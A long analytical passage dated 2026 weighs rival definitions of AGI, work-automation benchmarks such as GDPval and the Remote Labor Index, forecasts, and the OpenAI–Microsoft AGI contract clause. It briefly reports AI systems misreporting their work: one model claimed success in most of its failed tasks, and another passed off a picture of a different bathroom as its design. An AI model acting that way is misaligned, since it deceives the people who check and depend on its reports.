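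Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could reply that there was never a single bar, since the people who introduced the term already used it in different senses. They could add that reliability is a matter of performance and that people aren't perfectly reliable either. In an interview with Crockett (2025), *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas recalled a public debate with the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who had said that language models lack common sense. He asked her three or four of the questions that supposedly proved it, and she got one wrong. The story supports his complaint about double standards, but it doesn't show that people and models fail equally often. And if reliability doesn't count, the headline means much less than most readers would expect.

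Marcus and Davis also argue that a technology can have unexpected uses without being intelligent. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games and later used them to train AI, and scientists developed the web for sharing papers before shops began using it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have a good answer, which is that somebody had to write new software for each new use of the chips, whereas a chatbot's user only has to describe the task. Marcus and Davis point out that engineers in 2023 still preferred other methods for robotics, planning and games. This is a weak objection, because people with general intelligence also prefer specialized tools for some tasks, as accountants prefer calculators for arithmetic.

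Their objection to the phrase "the most important parts" is harder to answer. They argue that nobody can know which parts of AGI are the most important before somebody has built it, and that the missing parts might include planning and a lasting model of the world. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could only reply that generality is the most important part of what distinguishes these models from earlier AI, which doesn't tell us how much work is left.

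A reader who commented on Marcus's article asked how anyone could know, without examining terabytes of data, that the models hadn't already trained on the supposedly new tasks used to show in-context learning. Using an invented word such as "equiantonyms" reduces this risk, but a model may have seen many similar word games. Private tests, such as the unpublished games in ARC-AGI-3, provide better evidence than anything available in 2023.

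### Language as an "AGI-complete" task

Agüera y Arcas has since explained why he thinks training on text produces generality. A language model trains on one task, predicting the next word, just as a chess program trains only on chess. But in September 2026 he suggested to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

The phrase resembles a term from computer science. A problem is complete for a class of problems if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be turned into it, so a method for solving it can be used to solve the others. Predicting text seems to be similar, in that it can require solving other kinds of problems. To predict the last line of a bank statement, a model has to add up the other lines. Agüera y Arcas gave Crockett the example of multiplication tables. A model can memorise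 the products of one-digit numbers, but there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, so at some point finding a method for multiplying works better than memorising.

This claim depends on what "masters" means, though. If it means predicting every kind of text as well as possible, the claim is plausible for any task that can be expressed in text, but the models of 2023 hadn't mastered language. They wrote fluently and still failed at five-digit multiplication. If it means conversing fluently, they had mastered language but hadn't gained several other abilities. Agüera y Arcas points out that today's models can call on other programs to compensate for their weaknesses. This helps with multiplication, but the broad capacity then belongs to the model and its tools together.

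Musser objects that language and thought are separate in people, since some patients who lose their language through brain damage can still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that models don't have this clean separation. The patients also show only that a person can think without language. A direct counterexample to Agüera y Arcas's claim would be a system with excellent language and little other ability, which is how Marcus saw the chatbots of 2023.

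Joscha Bach and Goertzel, who helped establish the field of AGI, told Musser that today's systems still don't qualify. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text. His criterion, like Chollet's, is efficient learning. Goertzel thinks GPT-6 Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark. Under Legg's standard, however, matching Goertzel's abilities would count in the system's favor.

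Norvig has moved away from the argument. He told Digital Disruption that he doesn't like the term AGI, because it has no clear definition, and that there won't be a moment when people say it is here. He still thinks someone in 1990 who suddenly encountered a modern chatbot would have called it AGI. But he would rather work on making the systems safer and more reliable, and accepts that they need better reasoning and a better connection to the physical world.

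Agüera y Arcas's position is less clear than it was. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) considers how groups of AI agents and people might work together. According to the summary on the essay's web page, AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents, which suggests that it hasn't arrived yet. The wording may be an editor's, or Agüera y Arcas and his coauthors may now use the term in its more demanding sense.

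### The *Nature* commentary

In February 2026, four academics made a new case in *Nature* that AGI had arrived. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, titled their commentary "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear".

Their standard requires depth as well as breadth. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they want strong performance in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and not superficial engagement with them. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

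- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They believe that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because hardly any humans reach it. For the first tier, Johnson mentions a study in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

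Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used people only to mark out the range of tasks. Chen and his co-authors compare the system with individual people, who all have gaps in their knowledge and make mistakes. They also rely on accumulated evidence rather than a single decisive test, whereas the 2023 essay relies mainly on one new ability, in-context learning. LaMDA would do well by the essay's standard but would fall far short of the expert tier. One can therefore reject the claim about 2023 and accept the one about 2026.

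Critics of the commentary doubt that it applies one standard throughout. In a discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story noted that the commentators first describe AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismiss the requirement for a body as biased towards humans. Will Conner thought they dismissed agency, the ability to form and pursue one's own goals, too quickly. They had compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while only answering questions, and Conner wanted much more argument. They had also argued against requiring a body because people would call a disembodied alien or a brain in a vat intelligent. Conner replied that such examples may establish intelligence without establishing general intelligence. A critic in *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly complains that they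 switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which matters because some definitions of AGI, such as OpenAI's, require much more than an intelligent person has.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all, because a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible question, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. The table would have to be very large, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant because his point is about what intelligence means. For someone who defines AGI by what a system can do, the table would count as AGI if anyone could build it.

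Maudlin's other argument is more useful in practice. He compares AI to imitation fruit. A shopper who knows that many people are making convincing copies should look more closely than usual. Similarly, knowing how a system was developed should affect what we infer from its answers. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made much the same point about models trained for a particular exam.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied to the commentary in *Nature* and at greater length in Marcus's newsletter. They argue that success on benchmarks doesn't amount to general intelligence, and that very different processes can produce the same output. In one experiment they cite, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. This is a good reason to distrust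 the matching scores, but the difference was visible in the models' behaviour, so it supports improving tests more than abandoning them. They also treat the Turing test as a larger part of the commentary's case than it is. Their complaint that models cope badly with novelty describes the systems of early 2026, before Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

Comparing models with individual people raises another difficulty. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, likened the models' failings to neurological conditions, such as memory loss in Korsakoff's syndrome, and observed that patients with these conditions can still be generally intelligent. That is fair for each failing separately, but a system could have one patient's amnesia, another's poor spatial reasoning and a third's habit of inventing facts, and nobody with all three could hold down an ordinary job. A fairer test would compare the system's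 whole profile with that of one real person at a time, and ask whether the system could replace any of those people for a month.

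## OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter also judges an AI by whether it could do people's jobs. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", wording that OpenAI hadn't changed by June 2026. One of the company's promises depends on this definition. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI has committed to stop competing with that project and start helping it, typically once the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Until April 2026, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches, some of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft also depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

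### The wording of the Charter

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that works well only while a person guides it. If an AI drafts a contract and a solicitor corrects every page, together they may outperform a solicitor working alone, but the AI doesn't do so by itself. The Charter sets no limit on how much help the system can have. Employees also get instructions, feedback and a manager's approval, so a sensible rule would allow the AI as much supervision as an experienced person gets in the same job.

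A system that only equals humans does not outperform them. A system can also outperform people without replacing them. Chess programs have outperformed every grandmaster for years, and some people still earn a living from chess. The phrase "outperform humans" leaves open which humans to compare the system with and what counts as better. A translation that takes a minute and contains ten mistakes is faster and cheaper than a careful human translation, but its quality is lower.

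"Economically valuable work" doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Read literally, it includes bricklaying and nursing, so the AI would need capable robots or would have to outperform humans at almost all other work. The phrase also doesn't specify which year's work counts. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Remote Labor Index* that human calculators retrained for work the machines couldn't do when electronic calculators took over their jobs. An AI that can do most of the work of 2018 might therefore do less than half of the work people are paid for later. Mazeika and colleagues expect AI to be different, because a system with general abilities could learn the new jobs too.

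In 2023, OpenAI described AGI more loosely as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A system could fit one description and not the other. An AI that answers any question better than an expert, but can't work for an hour without help, is arguably smarter than humans without being highly autonomous. Robots that drive, clean, cook and pack boxes better than people might do a great deal of valuable work without being smarter than anyone. OpenAI's 2023 statement also describes the first AGI as just a point on a continuum of intelligence, whereas "most economically valuable work" suggests a boundary at half.

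### Ways of counting "most"

Half of what, though? Suppose an economy has only ten occupations, and an AI outperforms people in six of them.

| Occupation | AI outperforms people | Share of workers | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Yes | 8% | 14% |
| Accountants | Yes | 7% | 10% |
| Lawyers | Yes | 4% | 9% |
| Financial analysts | Yes | 5% | 8% |
| Translators | Yes | 4% | 4% |
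| Customer service agents | Yes | 12% | 10% |
| Nurses | No | 12% | 14% |
| Builders | No | 13% | 11% |
| Shop assistants | No | 20% | 12% |
| Cooks | No | 15% | 8% |
| **Total for "Yes"** | **6 of 10** | **40%** | **55%** |

This AI is AGI if one measures work by occupations or wages, but not if one measures it by number of workers. Counting only desk work excludes nurses, builders, shop assistants and cooks, and the AI then qualifies by all three measures.

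Counting occupations is the least reliable method, because it depends on how statisticians divide up the workforce. If they listed ward nurses, school nurses and theatre nurses separately, there would be twelve occupations and the AI would outperform humans in exactly half, which isn't most.

Wages are closest to the phrase "economically valuable", since they measure what employers pay for the work. But the AI itself can change wages. If its success halved the total pay in the six occupations, their share of all wages would fall from 55% to 38%, and the AI would no longer qualify despite being just as capable. The tester can avoid this by using wages from a fixed year before the AI came into use. The number of workers is a better guide to how many people the AI could affect, which may be what a government wants to know.

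### Tasks and jobs

An AI can be good at nearly every task in a job and still be unable to do the job. Suppose running a company's monthly payroll takes 20 steps, such as collecting timesheets, applying tax codes and sending the payments, and a mistake in any step spoils the result. As with the digits of a long multiplication, the chances multiply, so an AI that gets each step right with probability r gets the whole payroll right with probability r²⁰, if its mistakes are independent:

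| Steps right | Whole payrolls right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% |

An AI that is 95% reliable at each step therefore gets almost two out of three payrolls wrong. This calculation assumes that the AI never corrects its mistakes. If it noticed and fixed half of them, its reliability per step would rise to 97.5% and it would get about 60% of payrolls right. People make mistakes too, so whether a 36% success rate falls short of the Charter's standard depends on how often a payroll clerk gets everything right.

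An AI might beat the clerk at 18 of the 20 steps but be unable to do the other two, perhaps because they involve phoning a warehouse manager about a missing timesheet. It would then outperform people at 90% of the tasks but couldn't run a payroll by itself. "Work" could mean tasks or jobs, but "highly autonomous" suggests jobs, because a person would still have to do the remaining steps.

Even so, the share of tasks an AI can do matters for employment. A company with ten clerks could give the AI the 18 steps and keep one clerk to phone the managers, so nine people would lose their jobs even though the AI couldn't do the whole job of any of them.

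### GDPval

OpenAI's own test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), is the closest to the Charter's wording. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations with high total wages, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as forecasting a retailer's revenue or redesigning a factory floor so that people walk less. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

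In the first results, the top model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In updated results, the top model won or tied about 74%. Both figures include ties, so neither shows how often the AI outperformed the expert. An AI with 40% wins and 34% ties would score 74% but outperform the expert in fewer than half of the comparisons. However, experienced professionals are harder to outperform than the average worker, and the Charter requires only outperforming "humans".

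OpenAI now also uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. That gain doesn't show whether either model outperforms professionals at most of the work.

GDPval's results also show why autonomy matters. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, but somebody has to check its work. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review the AI's version. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, so the expert would have to redo the other 61%:

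109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 355 minutes

Including the few minutes GPT-5 takes to do the work, the total is about 360 minutes, which saves the expert less than 45 minutes. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so checking its work took more time than using it saved.

This calculation is somewhat harsh on GPT-5, because experts most often rated its losing work acceptable but not as good as the human expert's. But they rated about 3% of its failures catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a response that would have insulted a customer. The calculation leaves out the harm from these failures, and a single one could outweigh the time saved on a hundred other tasks.

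The tasks also come with fuller instructions than most work does, and the AI can't ask questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Even a perfect score would leave most of the 831 occupations in the wage data untested. Within the occupations GDPval does cover, up to 40% of the work can be non-digital, such as a nurse changing a dressing, and the test can't include it.

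### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested AI systems on whole freelance projects. They collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game design, audio and data analysis, mostly by buying past work from freelancers. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

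When the index came out in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded in 2.5% of projects. Obvious failures included videos of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes and a house that looked different in each picture. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the top score as 16.1%.) These models also had a better setup than their predecessors, including a second AI that criticised their drafts, which may explain some of the improvement.

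The result here also depends on whether one counts projects or their dollar value. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were mostly the cheaper ones, worth only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

For now, the evaluators have to be human. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that agreed with people about older AI models but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the true figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and deliver pictures of it. It made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a different bathroom. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, which AI systems still do badly.

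### AutomationBench

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is a benchmark from Zapier, a company that connects business software. It tests whether an agent can carry out office procedures across 47 simulated programs for things like email, calendars and customer records. The agent gets one instruction and can't ask for clarification.

In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and tell the right team. Two other customers have almost the same name, and the spreadsheet contains both an old exchange rate and the current one. The agent has to find the email that contains the rule about whom to notify. It must also notice that Meridian's parent company has an urgent support case, so another team needs to know about the deal. If it forgets that team, it fails the task, even if it does everything else correctly.

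In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score on AutomationBench, at 9.9%. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 41.4%, according to Zapier's Wade Foster in eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*. Foster put its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 28.8%, but Tech Trenches gives 13.3%, so the size of the improvement is unclear. By late November, the top score on Zapier's leaderboard was 56.3%. The best models completed 68% of the marketing tasks but 43% of the human resources tasks.

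The April models' reports on their own work were also unreliable. In 72% of its failures, Opus 4.7 reported that it had succeeded. This makes it hard to leave an agent unsupervised, because a manager has to check every task it reports as done, and checking a task like looking up an exchange rate can take as much work as doing it.

Scores depend heavily on the scoring method. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, a version that gives partial credit as long as the agent breaks no rules, has a top score of 79.3%. Zapier's strict scoring is closer to what a business needs.

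### Why the results disagree

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A document, spreadsheet or other file | A whole freelance project | A procedure across several programs |
| Comparison | A professional's work | A professional's work | A fixed list of results |
| Success | A win or a tie | A client would accept it | Every result is correct |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% | 9.9% |
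| Best later score | About 74% | 15.8% | 56.3% |

How ready a model seems for work can depend heavily on the test. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons in GDPval but completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Much of this is due to the kind of work each benchmark includes. GDPval has many reports and spreadsheets, which suit language models, while the Remote Labor Index has a lot of animation and 3D design. Difficulty also depends partly on how designers build the tasks. Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder if models solved them too easily, for instance by adding misleading records. On a set of simple tasks without such traps, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%.

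Task length doesn't consistently predict whether models succeed. The payroll calculation suggests that longer projects should fail more often, and models did win less often on GDPval's longer tasks. But in the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that take professionals longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Estimates of task length are also uncertain. OpenAI put the median task in GDPval's public subset at five hours, while *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) puts it at 2.34 hours.

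AutomationBench has no human scores, so it can't show whether an AI outperforms people. If office workers also completed 56% of its tasks under the same conditions, the best model would only equal them. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI with professionals, but they leave out physical work, teamwork and conversations with clients. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these two benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they warn that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. The results so far support the claim that AI can match professionals at many well-specified computer tasks, which is much less than the Charter requires.

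A direct test would draw jobs at random, weighted toward better-paid work, and give each one to an AI and to an ordinary employee for a month. The sample would have to be large. If the AI did better in 55% of 200 jobs, the margin of error would be about seven points, so the true share could easily be below half. With 1,000 jobs, the margin would be about three points, and the tester could be fairly confident that the AI had passed.

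### Ability, deployment and employment

Employment figures are an unreliable test of this definition, even though an AI that outperforms people at most work should eventually affect their jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That is fewer than one in a thousand US jobs. Some of these companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may have stopped hiring because of AI without saying so. The count also leaves out any jobs that AI created.

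Use of AI has spread much faster than job losses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the adoption of generative AI at close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But adoption doesn't show that AI outperforms people at their work, since someone can use a chatbot to improve an email even if it can't do her job as well as she does.

AGI may arrive without a sudden wave of layoffs. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how AI did on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found little evidence of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks, and mostly found gradual improvement across many tasks at once. If this continues, an AI could begin to outperform humans at more than half of economically valuable work without anyone noticing. The study only covered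 tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so the pattern may not hold for physical work such as cooking or building.

Employment figures also miss any capable system that the law or public distrust keeps out of use. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so they test ability directly. Cost can also delay adoption. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per freelance project, not much less than the $200 a professional charged for the median project. A client who would also have to check the result might prefer the freelancer.

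The opposite can happen too, when a cheap system displaces people who do better work. Suppose human agents solve 90% of customers' problems at $10 each, while a chatbot solves 70% at 50 cents each:

| 1,000 customers | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human agents | 900 | $10,000 |
| Chatbot | 700 | $500 |

The company may well choose the chatbot, even though it leaves 200 more customers without help. The company's human agents would then lose their jobs to a system that doesn't outperform them in quality.

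Aguilera Briones concludes that deciding whether a system meets an economic definition requires evidence that AI has replaced human labour. That standard is stricter than the Charter's, which requires a system to outperform people but not to replace them. Such evidence is also less reliable than this conclusion assumes, since the chatbot would provide plenty of it. Deployment is most informative when employers can choose freely between AI and human work at similar cost, and they still prefer the AI's work after months of experience with both. Even then, it is evidence only about the jobs where they made that choice, not about most work.

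### How the wording moves forecasts

Small differences in wording can shift forecasts of AGI's arrival by decades. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains that full automation requires deployment as well as ability.

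That can't be the whole explanation, because all respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some answered questions about "tasks" and others about "occupations". Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close, but they are 69 years apart. Perhaps "occupations" made people think of priests and nursery teachers, and "tasks" of things like writing code, but the medians alone can't confirm this.

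The Charter's definition is easier to meet than the condition in either forecast, because an AI that outperforms people at every task also outperforms them at most work. Anyone who accepts the 2047 forecast for every task should therefore expect AGI by OpenAI's definition by then or earlier. Sarma and colleagues use a definition that is slightly easier to meet than OpenAI's, because a system has to do most economically valuable work "at or above human level", so matching humans is enough.

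The forecasts are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Even with a single definition, asking the question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Forecasts that Sarma and colleagues published in 2026 put AGI much earlier than the survey did. Central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on growth in computing power fall in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where each question lists the tests an AI must pass, estimates have moved from about 50 years away to about five, counted from 2025. These forecasts use different definitions, so they can't simply be averaged. But Sarma and colleagues say better definitions wouldn't end the disagreement,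 because people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

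## Who may declare that AGI has been reached

Disagreement about the meaning of AGI does more harm in a contract than in a forecast. For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights as an investor in OpenAI depended on whether AGI had arrived, so the two companies needed a rule for deciding whether it had. They changed the rule more than once.

### The early clause and the $100 billion test

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would invest in it and become its preferred partner for selling some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Licensing would help pay for computing power without turning OpenAI into a product company. According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the partnership came with a condition that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. This condition would have kept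 AGI out of a commercial licence, in keeping with OpenAI's statement in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

Before October 2025, OpenAI's board had the right to declare AGI, according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler. Microsoft could therefore have lost rights it had paid for if OpenAI judged that AGI had been reached. The two companies could have disagreed about what "most" work means in the Charter's definition, with OpenAI measuring work by wages and Microsoft by the number of workers.

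The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive. That maximum was about $100 billion. The Information had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors, but the companies hadn't disclosed the agreement itself, so this test is known only from press reports.

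The number makes sense in a contract but less sense as a definition of intelligence. OpenAI had limited how much its early investors could earn, and the test let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could earn the investors that much. If the investors had negotiated a limit of $50 billion, the same AI would have counted as AGI at half the profit.

A system could pass the profit test without coming close to the Charter's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Suppose a chatbot that drafts emails and suggests recipes has 500 million subscribers, and OpenAI makes a profit of $5 a month on each:

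500 million × $5 × 12 = $30 billion a year

The chatbot would make $100 billion in three years and four months, even if it couldn't do a single job by itself.

A system could also meet the Charter's definition but earn OpenAI almost no profit. Suppose OpenAI builds a system that meets the definition by outperforming people at 80% of paid work, and three competitors release equally good systems in the same month. The four companies cut their prices until they barely cover the cost of chips and electricity, so the benefit goes to the customers.

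OpenAI could reply that the reported test requires only the "ability" to generate the profits, and that its system would have made $100 billion without the competition. But somebody would then have to estimate profits in a market that doesn't exist, and the test would lose its main attraction, which is that accountants can apply it.

### The expert panel

OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025 and signed a new agreement with Microsoft, which then held roughly 27% of the company. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

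A lot of money depended on when the panel verified AGI. According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue and would continue until then. With revenue of $30 billion a year, for example, OpenAI could save about $6 billion if the panel verified AGI a year earlier, while Microsoft would gain from a delay.

The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration but not a late one, because the experts had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. If OpenAI stayed quiet, perhaps to avoid attention from regulators, the published terms gave nobody else the right to start the process.

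The published terms also didn't define AGI. TechRadar wrote that the deal turned AGI from a buzzword into a formal milestone, but that nobody knew who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or how they would decide. Which experts should sit on the panel depends on the definition. Accountants could apply the $100 billion test, but the Charter's definition would need people who understand many kinds of work, and Legg's would need psychologists.

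In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it hadn't changed (OpenAI, 2026). The contract therefore contained a definition, but the companies didn't say in the statement whether it was still the profit test.

### The amendment of April 2026

Two months later, on April 27, the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In exchange, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of the revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

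The table compares the terms that the companies announced in October and April.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
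| Limits on computing power if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

Sources disagree about how much of the AGI clause is left. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a publication for Microsoft's customers, read the payment wording to mean that the "until AGI" condition had gone. Willison also considered the clause dead, "as far as I can tell". Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because it isn't clear from the public documents whether the panel still has a function. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

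The April announcement makes clear that the payments and the exclusive licence no longer depend on AGI, but not whether the conditions in the last two rows of the table still apply. Brockman, who is in a good position to know, implied that those conditions have gone too, but he was answering a question at a press briefing. The full contract isn't public, so it is unclear whether it still contains a definition of AGI or provides for a panel.

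The amendment made it easier for OpenAI to claim AGI. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had a strong incentive to contest it. Brockman said 129 days after the amendment that he personally believed AGI had arrived, and he left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

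Tech Trenches points out the order of these events but accepts that it doesn't establish a motive. The old terms also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI, because verification would have ended its payments. The amendment removed both that incentive and the panel's check on it.

OpenAI still has other reasons to care about the label. In June 2026, it announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and at about the same time Altman set out a plan to give everyone a "personal AGI", as Fortune (2026) reported. Investors may pay more for OpenAI's shares if they believe it has built AGI, regardless of its contract with Microsoft.

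### AGI in OpenAI's own statements

OpenAI also published new principles in April 2026. Its 2018 Charter is largely about preparing for AGI. In it, OpenAI worries that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety precautions, and promises to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. The new principles are more about the AI that people already use. According to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), their main concerns are the concentration of power, the distribution of economic gains and the need for huge data centres. The article concludes that OpenAI has played down the importance of AGI. Readers still have to consult the Charter for OpenAI's definition of the term.

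OpenAI's June 2026 plan, *Built for broad benefit*, makes the meaning of AGI less clear. Altman and Pachocki (2026) write about a "post-AGI world", as if AGI were an event that changes society, but they also want to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", as if it were a product. By the Charter's definition, each person would then have a system that outperforms humans at most paid work, in many cases including that person's job. Yet Altman and Pachocki write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". The two ideas are compatible, because people can keep doing work that a machine does better, but Altman and Pachocki don't explain which work that would be.

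Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", as quoted by Tech Trenches. Aguilera Briones observes that Altman questions the term while OpenAI raises money on the promise of building AGI. These positions can be consistent, because a term can give investors a rough idea of a company's ambition and still be too vague to determine whether a particular system qualifies. Brockman went further in September, calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

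However, a spiritual concept is a poor basis for OpenAI's promise to help a rival project that is close to AGI. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and doesn't give anyone outside OpenAI the authority to decide that a project is close enough. OpenAI would have to make that judgment itself, knowing that it could lose much of its business if it decided that a rival was close enough.

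### An audit of the five definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a set of questions to ask about any definition of AGI: who wrote it, who gains from the result, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check or appeal the decision, and who can revise the definition. He compares a definition written by a company with a stake in the result to a safety standard written by the firm that has to follow it. Even if the standard is technically excellent, the public has reason to want someone else to check it.

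He applies these questions to OpenAI's Charter. The table extends them to the other four definitions.

| | Employer at the time | Who could gain from a "yes" | Who certifies | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | In 2001, not yet DeepMind, which he later co-founded; Google DeepMind for the recent wordings | Google, if its own system qualified | Teams that search for failures; he doesn't say who appoints them | Legg, who has reworded it several times |
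| Shanahan | Imperial College London | No obvious company in 2015 | Nobody | Shanahan |
| OpenAI | OpenAI, then a non-profit | OpenAI | Nobody under the Charter; an expert panel under the 2025 contract | OpenAI, by an undisclosed internal process |
| Suleyman | Inflection AI, a chatbot company he co-founded | Companies that sell AI agents | Nobody, though an auditor could check the accounts | Suleyman |
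| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Google and Stanford | Google and other makers of chatbots | The two authors made the judgment themselves | The two authors; it has no score to change |

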